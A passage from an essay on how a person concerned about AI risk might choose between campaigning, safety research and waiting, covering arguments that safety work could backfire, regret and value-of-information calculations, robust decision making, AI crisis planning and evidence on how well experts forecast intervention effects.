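Safety work could also do harm by succeeding for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, ask us to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI if three assumptions hold:

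1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen. By this they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

If all three assumptions are true, safety measures make the expected outcome worse. The second and third need to hold only on average. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, but they find it surprisingly hard to refute. They discuss three kinds of reply.

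On the optimistic view, safety improves fast enough to prevent the failure altogether. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent in the first year. If it stays at 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster within a century is about 63 per cent, and one will almost certainly happen eventually. If the annual chance instead halves every year, the probability that a disaster ever happens is only about 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if protective and destructive powers grew together, chance fluctuations would sometimes leave the destructive ones ahead.

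Mitigation means limiting the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation is valuable, but they think people and equipment are too unreliable to contain a very powerful AI. They add that mitigation can make the date of failure more variable, which is dangerous if the damage grows steeply over time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2, or 34 units.

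Holists look beyond the first failure. One hopes to learn from it, and another thinks that AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. A third considers disasters that nobody can prevent. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be much larger, but fewer people will die in total. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village, but reply that nobody can be so sure about future AI disasters, and that a small one might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one.

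The village is a counterexample to the second assumption, on which the argument mostly depends. A fall ends the climb, but AI companies could carry on after a disaster. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, the first failure will kill 10,000 people. With the measure, the first failure will come later and kill a million, unless the measure prevents it altogether. If the early disaster would definitely end AI development, the measure is worth having only if it has more than a 99 per cent chance of preventing the later one. Allowing that the measure might prevent the failure therefore makes little difference by itself. But if the early disaster has only a 10 per cent chance of ending development, and the million deaths otherwise follow, the measure is worth having if it has more than a 9 per cent chance of preventing them. The choice then depends on whether the early disaster or the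 safety measure is more likely to prevent the later disaster.

The engineer has another reason to doubt the second assumption. She is trying to prevent extinction, and an AI that can already kill everyone doesn't become a greater extinction threat by growing more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if the damage an AI can do has a maximum, their argument works only until AI might be able to reach it. They suggest there may be no maximum, because an AI could enslave and torture people as well as kill them.

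The third assumption holds for only some safety work. If the critics of RLHF are right, it holds for that method, which made AI systems useful enough to attract more money. A method that detects a dangerous model and leads its developer to shut it down may have the opposite effect. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that some people want above all to halt AI development, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. Another thought the paper's point excellent, but noted that companies seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising alignment method. If so, withholding safety work won't stop them from building more powerful systems.

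### When only cautious companies use the methods

A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, sets out a different way for research to backfire. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The post's argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
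3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong movement for regulation, cautious companies will adopt more of the safety methods that outside researchers propose.

The post compares three scenarios. In the worst, which it identifies with the present, safety research is strong and regulation is weak. Researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, cautious companies adopt them and slow down, and reckless companies don't. Investors then favour the faster companies, whose AI also helps to improve itself, and the cautious ones soon become irrelevant. When research and regulation are both weak, cautious companies use only their own safeguards and stay close enough to compete for the lead. In the best scenario, research and regulation are both strong. Every company has to meet the new standards, and the delays give researchers time to solve the remaining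 problems.

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument requires. In it, a cautious company and a reckless one compete to build the first AI that could cause a catastrophe. The post doesn't discuss the combination in the fourth row.

| Research and regulation | Chance that the cautious company leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the reckless one leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
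| Weak research, weak regulation | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Strong research, weak regulation | 35% | 5% | 30% | 21.25% |
| Strong research, strong regulation | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Weak research, strong regulation | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

In the second row, research halves the risk from the cautious company but raises the overall risk, because the company's chance of leading falls by 15 percentage points. If it had fallen by less than 10 points, research would have lowered the overall risk even without regulation. The argument therefore depends on how much the new methods slow the company that adopts them. According to the post's caveats, its chance of leading might fall by less if companies find cheaper ways to run safety tests, if investors and customers prefer safer companies, or if reckless companies lose time repairing their mistakes. Reckless companies might also adopt a few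 of the methods. If that lowered their risk from 30 to 27 per cent in the second row, the overall risk would fall to 19.3 per cent, and the research would again be worthwhile.

The post calls its second premise perhaps the weakest, and concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. It cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as evidence that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, is further evidence. According to Semafor, the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

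This supports the premise that cautious companies expect their caution to put them at a commercial disadvantage, but it casts doubt on the post's assumption that their leaders' values protect them from commercial pressure. If cautious companies relax their standards under this pressure, they may keep up with reckless companies, but they will also make less use of the research. The research might then have neither the benefit nor the harm shown in the table, and the risk might stay near 20 per cent.

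Companies also sometimes copy each other's precautions, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. This is evidence that adoption won't stay uneven forever, although such a promise requires much less sacrifice than a long delay.

A law can make reckless companies adopt safety methods they would otherwise ignore. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they don't comply. Safety researchers can therefore influence even companies that don't care about safety, since a regulator can ask why a company isn't using a method that works. But a fine may not deter a company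 that expects to earn far more by leading the field, and a company might avoid the rules by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. A law with penalties should make adoption more even than the voluntary White House accord does, but only if the regulator is willing to impose them.

### How research and public pressure depend on each other

In the last table, strong research lowers the risk by 5 percentage points if regulation is strong, but raises it by 1.25 points if regulation is weak. Strong regulation lowers the risk by 5 points if research is weak and by 11.25 points if research is strong. On these numbers, each is more valuable when the other is strong, and only research can raise the risk on its own. Regulation could also raise the risk if, for example, it drove development to a country with weaker rules.

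Research depends most on public pressure when a method is expensive for the company that uses it and mainly protects other people, as with a test that delays a profitable model by six months. When a method is cheap or makes a product more reliable, companies may adopt it without any law. The engineer should ask whether the companies would have developed such a method themselves. She could still do a great deal of good by working on a cheap method that no company has enough reason to develop, perhaps because its competitors would benefit just as much.

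Public pressure for a law depends on technical research when the law has to specify what companies must do. A regulator can require a test for deception only if a working test exists, and can require a company to fix the problem only if there is a known way to fix it. Otherwise companies may satisfy the law with paperwork. Campaigners who want a complete halt need less alignment research, but they still need technical work on ways to check that companies and countries comply.

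Research takes years, but an incident can make politicians act within weeks. If the engineer expects strict rules soon, she therefore has a good reason to start on the methods now, even if no company would use them today. If she expects no rules and thinks the methods would slow only the most cautious companies, she should choose less burdensome methods or help campaign for the rules.

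## Waiting, learning and spreading effort

The engineer could divide her three years between campaigning and research, spend the first months finding out which situation she is in, or start on one option and change plans when she learns more.

### Dividing the three years

If the engineer only wants to limit how far she could fall short of the best choice in each situation, she prefers communication to research or doing nothing. This shortfall is called regret, and the rule, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The last row of the table assumes that spending half as much time produces half the effect.

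| Plan | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Communicate | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Technical work | 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Half communication, half technical work | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The largest regret from the even split is smaller than from any single option, because research makes up for part of campaigning's shortfall in A and campaigning does the same for research in B. A mixture that includes some inaction reduces the largest regret further. If she spends 20 months campaigning, eight and a half on research and seven and a half in her ordinary career, her regret is about 4.0 in every situation.

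These mixtures limit her worst mistake but don't improve her average result. With equal credences, the even split is worth +0.67 millionths, compared with +1.0 for campaigning full time, so someone who trusts her credences should specialise.

Like the worst-case rule, minimax regret ignores credences. If the engineer were 99 per cent sure of Situation C and had to choose one of the three original options, she would still campaign under this rule, raising the risk by nearly 6 millionths in expectation. The ranking can also depend on an option she would reject. Suppose someone proposes a reckless project worth +12 in A and −20 in both B and C. Its largest regret is 28, so she rejects it. But its +12 raises the regret of communication in A to 11. Technical work is now the best of the four, because its largest regret is still 10.

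A split makes more sense when the first months of each kind of work achieve the most, for instance because she knows only a few journalists and will soon have spoken to all of them. It also helps when the two kinds of work support each other, as research and regulation often do. But if a campaign needs two years of full-time work before it wins anything, 18 months of campaigning achieves nothing and takes that time away from research. Diversifying protects investors because their holdings rarely all fall together, but a split doesn't protect her in Situation C, where both kinds of work do harm.

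Many other people work on AI risk, so the field can diversify even if each person specialises. If nearly everyone else campaigns, the engineer adds more variety by doing research full time than by dividing her time between research and campaigning.

### What an answer would be worth

If the engineer gives A, B and C equal credence, her best option without further information is communication, with an expected value of +1.0 millionths. If she knew her situation, she would do technical work in A for +6, communicate in B for +8 and do nothing in C. If she can learn her situation before choosing, her expected value is therefore (6 + 8 + 0)/3, or +4.67. The value of perfect information is the difference, 3.67 millionths, which is more than three times the expected value of her best option without it.

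But learning takes time. If it uses a share *s* of her three years, and the benefits she can still achieve shrink in proportion, she expects 4.67 × (1 − *s*), which is more than 1.0 as long as *s* is below about 79 per cent. She could study the question for 28 months, act on the answer for the remaining eight, and still expect slightly more benefit than from campaigning for all 36.

A clear answer would also let her rank options that her imprecise credences leave unranked. The table compares a year of study, followed by two years of the best option, with the best she could do by choosing immediately.

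| Credences in A, B and C | Study for a year, then act | Best immediate choice |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | +3.11 | +1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | +3.07 | +1.7 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | +1.87 | 0 |

Studying first is better under all three weightings, so the maximality rule doesn't allow her to choose any of the original options straight away. She should therefore study first, even if she doesn't know which weighting is right.

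This result depends mainly on the assumption that a year of study gives a clear and correct answer. Suppose instead that the study indicates the right situation half the time and is otherwise equally likely to indicate either of the others. With equal credences, following its answer is worth 1.5 millionths before she counts the time the study takes, so the study is worthwhile only if it takes less than a year. Under the middle weighting, following its answer is worth 1.65 millionths even if the study takes no time, which is no better than technical work. Under the last weighting it is worth zero, which is no better than doing nothing, so the deadlock returns.

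If the study were right only 40 per cent of the time, someone with equal credences would campaign whatever the result. The study would be worthless to her, even though it would be more accurate than guessing, which has a one-in-three chance of being correct, because information has value in this calculation only if it could change her choice.

She can fairly easily check whether companies already use the safety methods that researchers have published, which would help her tell A from B. It is much harder to learn whether publicity and research bring the danger closer, because she would have to know how fast AI would have developed without them.

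### Learning by acting

Some things can be learned only by acting. An engineer may learn more about whether officials will listen by spending a year asking them than by spending it reading about campaigns. If a year of campaigning would show her which situation she is in as clearly as a year of study would, she could campaign for a year and spend the other two on whatever turned out to be best. In Situation A, for instance, she would get a third of the +1 from communication and two thirds of the +6 from technical work.

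| Plan | A | B | C | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study for a year, then act | +4 | +5.33 | 0 | +3.11 | 2.67 |
| Campaign for a year, then adjust | +4.33 | +8 | −2 | +3.44 | 2 |

Campaigning first is slightly better on both measures, but only if the damage in Situation C stops when she stops campaigning. Publicity that has attracted investors to AI may continue to attract them afterwards. If the first year of campaigning alone caused the full −6, the average would fall to +2.11, the largest regret would rise to 6, and she should study first.

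The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who preserves a wild valley now can still build on it later, but can't restore it after building. If better information about the valley's value is coming, preserving it allows the developer to use that information. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives even someone who isn't averse to risk a reason to delay an irreversible step, in addition to any reason she would find by comparing the expected benefits of building and preserving.

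Publishing a research method has the same structure. Suppose that over three years a publication is equally likely to reduce the risk by 4 millionths or raise it by 3, and that everyone will know which in a year. Publishing now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3, or +0.5. Waiting a year and publishing only if the method is safe is worth 0.5 × 2/3 × 4, or +1.33. Waiting is better because the method can't be withdrawn once it is published. If the engineer could withdraw it after a year of harm, publishing now would be worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1, or +1.5, and she shouldn't wait.

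But if nobody will learn whether the method is safe until somebody uses it, waiting only wastes a year. The engineer should instead look for a smaller trial, such as sharing the method with two companies under an agreement. Delay can be irreversible too. A legislature that passes an AI law this year may not reopen the subject for a decade, so waiting doesn't always keep options open the way it does for the owner of the valley.

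### Testing a plan against many futures

The engineer's table has three columns, but a government planning for decades faces thousands of possible futures. For such decisions, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out a method called robust decision making. They call a strategy robust if it has little regret across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of everyone with a stake in the decision. The method has five steps:

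1. Choose some strategies and measures of success, list what is uncertain, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. Run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Search for the futures in which a promising strategy has high regret, and find out what they have in common.
4. Revise the strategy, usually so that it responds to new information, and test it again.
5. Work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another strategy became preferable.

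Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, using a simple model of a rich North and a poor South. They began with 16 fixed strategies, each of which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. Every strategy failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. Modest efforts were too weak if growth outpaced cleaner technology, while a crash programme was wasteful if the problem would largely have gone away without it. One modest strategy would have seemed safe if tested only on the three scenarios they borrowed from an earlier study, since it did well in all of them, but it failed when they changed the assumptions slightly.

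They then tried a target that required governments to do whatever was necessary to keep pollution per unit of output from rising. A computer search found futures in which meeting the target was so expensive that it wrecked the South's economy. So they added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the annual cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's output. This strategy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of them, unchecked pollution caused repeated epidemics.

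Another strategy did better in those 51 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other future before policymakers should switch to that strategy. The 51 would then have a combined probability of a little under one fifth. Policymakers who can't agree on a probability for every future may still agree that the combined probability of these 51 is lower than a fifth.

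The engineer can likewise ask how low her credence in C must be for communication to beat doing nothing. If A and B are equally likely, it must be below about 43 per cent. She may be confident that it is, even if she can't say whether it is 15 or 30 per cent.

Lempert and colleagues warn that the method is most vulnerable when the range of futures is too narrow, and advise analysts to include futures that may be impossible rather than leave out one that matters. To widen the range, they asked a panel of colleagues to suggest surprises that might defeat the safety valve. A computer can search thousands of combinations of uncertainties, but people have to list those uncertainties first, so the method reduces unawareness only to the extent that its users think of new ones.

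### Water for Lima

Lima is the second largest desert city in the world, and its water company, SEDAPAL, had a plan to build 14 reservoirs, tunnels, and treatment and desalination plants. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) tested the plan against 300 combinations of future demand and river flow. They counted the supply as reliable if the city could meet at least 90 per cent of demand about 90 per cent of the time.

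Without new projects, the supply would become unreliable by 2040 if demand passed about 920 million cubic metres a year, and SEDAPAL expected 1,125 million. Building every project would prevent this in many futures, but not in the driest ones or those with the highest demand. Kalra and colleagues then looked for cheaper combinations and found a set of ten projects that was as reliable as the best set under the full $2.48 billion budget but cost about a quarter less, at $1.83 billion. Six of those ten, costing $1.24 billion, would be enough if demand matched the forecast and the rivers flowed as they had in the past.

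Four of the 14 projects reduced the city's total supply in some futures, because they took water from other parts of the system that would have used it better. One of the four was by far the most cost-effective project on the list, and Kalra and colleagues kept it in every recommended set. The chance of backfiring was no reason to reject it, since they could see how often it backfired and how much water it supplied otherwise.

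In the end, they advised SEDAPAL to build the projects that help in every future. It should monitor demand, river flow and the feasibility of the hardest projects, and build the others only if the results justified it. If two crucial projects proved impossible, it should drop most of the rest and spend the money on reducing demand.

SEDAPAL could use this method because its engineers know how water moves through rivers and pipes, and the company can measure whether it meets demand. Nobody has a comparable model of how a campaign or a research paper changes the probability of extinction, and estimates of those effects are disputed.

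### Planning for AI crises

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by asking what governments should be able to do in an emergency rather than how likely each emergency is. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans for one didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

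The team collected scenarios in which AI escapes human control, helps someone concentrate power, assists a biological attack, or assists a cyber attack. For each of these four kinds, they looked for a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They did this to avoid the bias of an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism. They then judged whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and what harm it might do to others.

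The ranking of capabilities was nearly the same under most of the decision rules tested. The abilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries came near the top almost every time. If this holds up, governments could start building these capabilities before they agree on how cautious to be. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32 per cent.

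Some scenarios in which humans lose control of AI needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. In those scenarios, spreading money thinly over all 12 and finishing none would be a mistake, because a single gap could defeat the whole response. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and the ratings are their own opinions rather than the output of a tested model. A forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, suggests generating thousands of scenarios by computer, but that would require the kind of model the engineer lacks.

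### Side effects of learning

DiGiovanni denies that doing research, saving money or building a movement avoids the problem of cluelessness. If someone saves money for a better opportunity, others may copy her and neglect an urgent project that would have worked. If she studies which interventions are robust, she may come to favour one that is worse than what she would have done otherwise. Recruiting people and gaining influence over AI companies carry the same risks as a public campaign. He thinks people overlook these effects because they give special weight to the consequences they intend.

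The point about movements is right, since recruiting is a form of communication, but it is less convincing when applied to a year of private study. In the example, studying first has its smallest advantage, 1.37 millionths, when compared with technical work under the middle weighting. To cancel that advantage, the side effects of studying would have to do more harm than a year of full-time technical work does in Situation C, where that work raises the risk by 1 millionth. An engineer who reads, interviews people and keeps her conclusions to herself is unlikely to do that much damage to people now alive. The side effects of a year's reading are much harder to bound for someone with DiGiovanni's impartial aim.

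Critics add that people learn successfully in many fields, and ask why knowledge should become untrustworthy when the aim is impartial. One answer is that information can be unhelpful to someone with imprecise credences. For example, the engineer might know that a coin is fair and have a credence in some disputed claim that runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone reliable then tells her that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Her credence in heads, which was one half, now also runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this dilation, and it means that someone with imprecise credences may sometimes prefer not to know. This is a puzzle for the theory, but a study that clearly identified the engineer's situation would narrow her credences. She has more reason to fear that the study will be inconclusive than that it will do harm.

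### How much time is left

If the chance to influence AI lasts three years, a year of study uses a third of it. If it lasts only 15 months, the study uses 80 per cent, and the engineer with equal credences should act immediately, even if the study would give a perfect answer.

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The definition is demanding, because the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

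The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, instead tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace lasted three years, the length would double eight or nine times, and AI that can now do a day's work could do one or two years' work. Both forecasts can be right, since AI could complete very long programming projects while still falling short of the best professionals in many other jobs.

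The engineer's deadline could be earlier than either figure. An AI could become dangerous before it mastered every office job, and her chance to affect a law or a company's plans might close well before either happens. She can estimate how likely that chance is to pass while she studies. This calculation assumes that if it passes, the study achieves nothing, whereas campaigning from the start would have kept its full value of +1.0. A year of study with a clear answer is then worthwhile if she puts the probability of missing her chance below about 68 per cent. If the study is right only half the time, it isn't worth a year even if that probability is zero.

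*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to prepare for a range of timelines and to choose in advance the signs that would make them revise their plans. Its examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The engineer could use such signs to decide whether to end her study early. She would have to choose ones that appear soon enough to leave time to act, because a company that had automated most of its research might already be moving too fast for a new campaign or safety method to affect it.

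## How well people predict which interventions work

Much of the disagreement between these positions depends on whether people can predict the direction of an effect better than chance. If they can, the engineer has good reason to act on her best estimate; otherwise, the case for ranking nothing is much stronger. At Karnofsky's odds of 51 to 49, a project that would either lower or raise the risk by 5 millionths was worth only +0.1. If projects of this kind help as often as they harm, and the engineer can tell which is which 65 per cent of the time, a project she judges helpful is worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 5, or +1.5.

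Nobody has a track record of predicting which interventions prevent extinction. Controlled trials provide the best evidence about how well people predict the effects of interventions in general, because researchers can compare forecasts with measured results, but most of these trials study small changes in behaviour over a few weeks. Forecasts of catastrophe are more relevant to existential risk, though few of them can be checked yet. Past attempts to control nuclear and biological technology are more relevant still, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

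### Forecasts of trial results

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had nearly 10,000 people press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 sets of instructions offering different payments or appeals. They showed 208 academic experts the results for three of these and asked them to forecast the other 15. The average of their forecasts did well, correlating at 0.77 with the results and typically missing by about 5 per cent of the average score.

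The average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Averaging five forecasts cut the typical error from 169 points to 114. Professors with more citations were no more accurate than others, and neither were people who had written a paper on the kind of incentive in question. Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting scores but equally good at ranking the treatments.

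Someone choosing between two policies mainly needs to know which is better. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how well 863 academic experts could predict this, using seven large trials of policies such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training. Only 65 per cent of individual experts picked the better of two policies. If 25 such people made independent mistakes, a majority of them would be right about 94 per cent of the time, but people who have read the same research tend to make the same mistakes. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, reviewed 104 papers that collected forecasts and found that some ways of combining forecasts were better than guessing for choosing policies.

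Experts are worse at predicting the size of an effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists with the results of five studies. The first three rows of the table come from that paper. The last comes from an experiment that Evans and colleagues describe, in which researchers handed in supposedly lost wallets to see whether anyone would contact the owner.

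| What people forecast | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from an encouragement programme | +2.5 | about +0.17 |
| Effect of a nudge, such as a reworded letter, on the share of people who do what it encourages (percentage points) | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| Effect on the key-pressing score of paying people two weeks late | −71 | −25 |
| Effect on the share of wallets returned of putting $94 in them (percentage points) | −3 | +27 |

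In the first three rows, the experts predicted the right direction but greatly overestimated the effect. In the last row, they got the direction wrong. Economists expected people to be slightly less likely to return a wallet if it held more money, but people were far more likely to return it.

The gym figures come from an experiment that Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in 2021. They assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to 53 programmes of messages and small rewards, or to a control group. Collins (2022) reports in *Megastudy scepticism* that 24 of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase in visits. One had a negative estimate, too small to distinguish from zero. The practitioners whose forecasts Bowen analysed overestimated the effect of every programme, so their average forecast had the right direction for the other 52. Assuming that every programme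 helps would have given the right direction equally often.

The forecasters also failed to predict which programmes would work best. Collins thinks this was a weak test of their ability. Each person rated only three programmes, so hardly anyone could compare similar ones. Most programmes also had fewer than a thousand participants, too few to distinguish good ones from slightly better ones. He notes that in a later trial of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, lay people's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6, while forecasts by the scientists who designed the messages did not correlate with them.

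Bowen also found that a rule predicting no effect for any programme had a far smaller average squared error than the gym forecasts. This gives the engineer another good reason, besides the optimizer's curse, to shrink her estimates. It isn't a reason to think she can't predict the direction of an effect, since predicting zero for everything gives her no way to choose between options.

Forecasters don't always exaggerate effects, and Bowen and Collins disagree about whether they did in the flu trial. Bowen reports that the scientists expected the messages to raise vaccination by 4.5 percentage points when the true figure was 2.1, while Collins reports that they underestimated the increase by about a quarter. Bowen's estimate is very imprecise, so a few extreme forecasts may explain the difference. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed a larger data set of 53,298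 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite good at predicting which effects were larger. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

These studies cover only interventions that researchers can assign at random. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, point out that messages and incentives are easier to assign this way than laws and policies, and that most experiments of this type have followed people for no more than a month or two. The engineer might trust a group's forecast of which leaflet will bring more people to a meeting, but few of the forecasts in this literature resemble a forecast of whether a law would make AI developers more careful.

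### A programme that increased offending

Trials have also found that some popular programmes do harm. In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described the violence of prison life, hoping to frighten them away from crime. An Oscar-winning documentary, *Scared Straight!*, reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed stayed out of trouble for the next three months, and many other places copied the programme.

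The film had no comparison group. When the criminologist James Finckenauer added one, he found that 41 per cent of the teenagers who visited Rahway committed new offences within six months, compared with 11 per cent of those who didn't visit. His result is doubtful on its own, because some of the agencies that referred teenagers had not followed his random assignment. But Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later reviewed nine randomised trials of such programmes, and in the seven with usable data, taking part multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7. If 30 in every 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, about 42 would offend after a visit.

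Nobody collected formal forecasts before these trials, so we can't say what share of experts got the direction of the effect wrong. The officials who ran the programmes clearly expected them to help, and fear of prison could plausibly have deterred teenagers from crime. Researchers discovered the mistake because they could follow hundreds of teenagers and count their offences. If a programme were meant to prevent a danger that can occur at most once, its supporters could go on believing in it indefinitely even if it was harmful.

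Scared Straight shows that a sensible-looking intervention can backfire, but not that interventions usually do. People cite it because its result was so surprising, whereas none of the 53 gym programmes clearly reduced attendance. The engineer's options, campaigns and safety research, are probably more likely to backfire than gym programmes because they affect competitors, investors and governments who respond in their own interest, but she can't estimate how often from either case.

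### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the forecasts for Clancy's calculation, ran in 2022. About 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half specialists. They made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussion within their own group, after debate with the other group, and after reading what other teams had written. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

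The superforecasters and specialists still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5 per cent chance that by 2050 a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, while the median specialist gave 8 per cent. For 2100 the figures were 4 and 10.25 per cent. Clancy considers these the best forecasts available, but not necessarily correct. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay prizes, so on some questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages participants to think carefully about the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

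In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, checked the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July. Participants also overestimated progress in some climate technologies.

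The institute found no relationship between short-term accuracy and a person's estimate of long-term risk. If the accurate forecasters had agreed about extinction, others could have given their view more weight. Someone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability may not have underestimated its danger, which depends on how controllable the systems are and how people use them. The follow-up therefore weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates, but gives little support to the higher ones.

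In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability needs some basis. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory and observations of asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor see neither a suitable set of past cases nor an adequate theory for extinction caused by AI, so they regard a forecast of it as only someone's personal judgement expressed as a number. Success at forecasting elections also doesn't establish that a person can forecast very rare events, because a good score on ordinary questions hardly depends on telling tiny probabilities apart.

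Forecasts of unlikely disasters are hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, if the first forecaster is right, and about 90 per cent if the second is. The result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 2.5, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because there are not 100 comparable disasters to test them against.

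The engineer can accept much of this and still need credences, because she has to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more persuasive against a government that would justify an expensive or intrusive policy with one disputed percentage. Like Lempert and colleagues, they prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. But the engineer isn't sure her policy would reduce the risk rather than increase it, and she would still be unsure if everyone agreed on the size of the risk.

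### A forecast of an effect is not a measurement

Most questions in the tournament were about how likely a disaster is, not how much a given measure would change that likelihood. Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), covered safeguards directly. Its participants were 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the specialists assumed that AI systems could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger protections on AI models.

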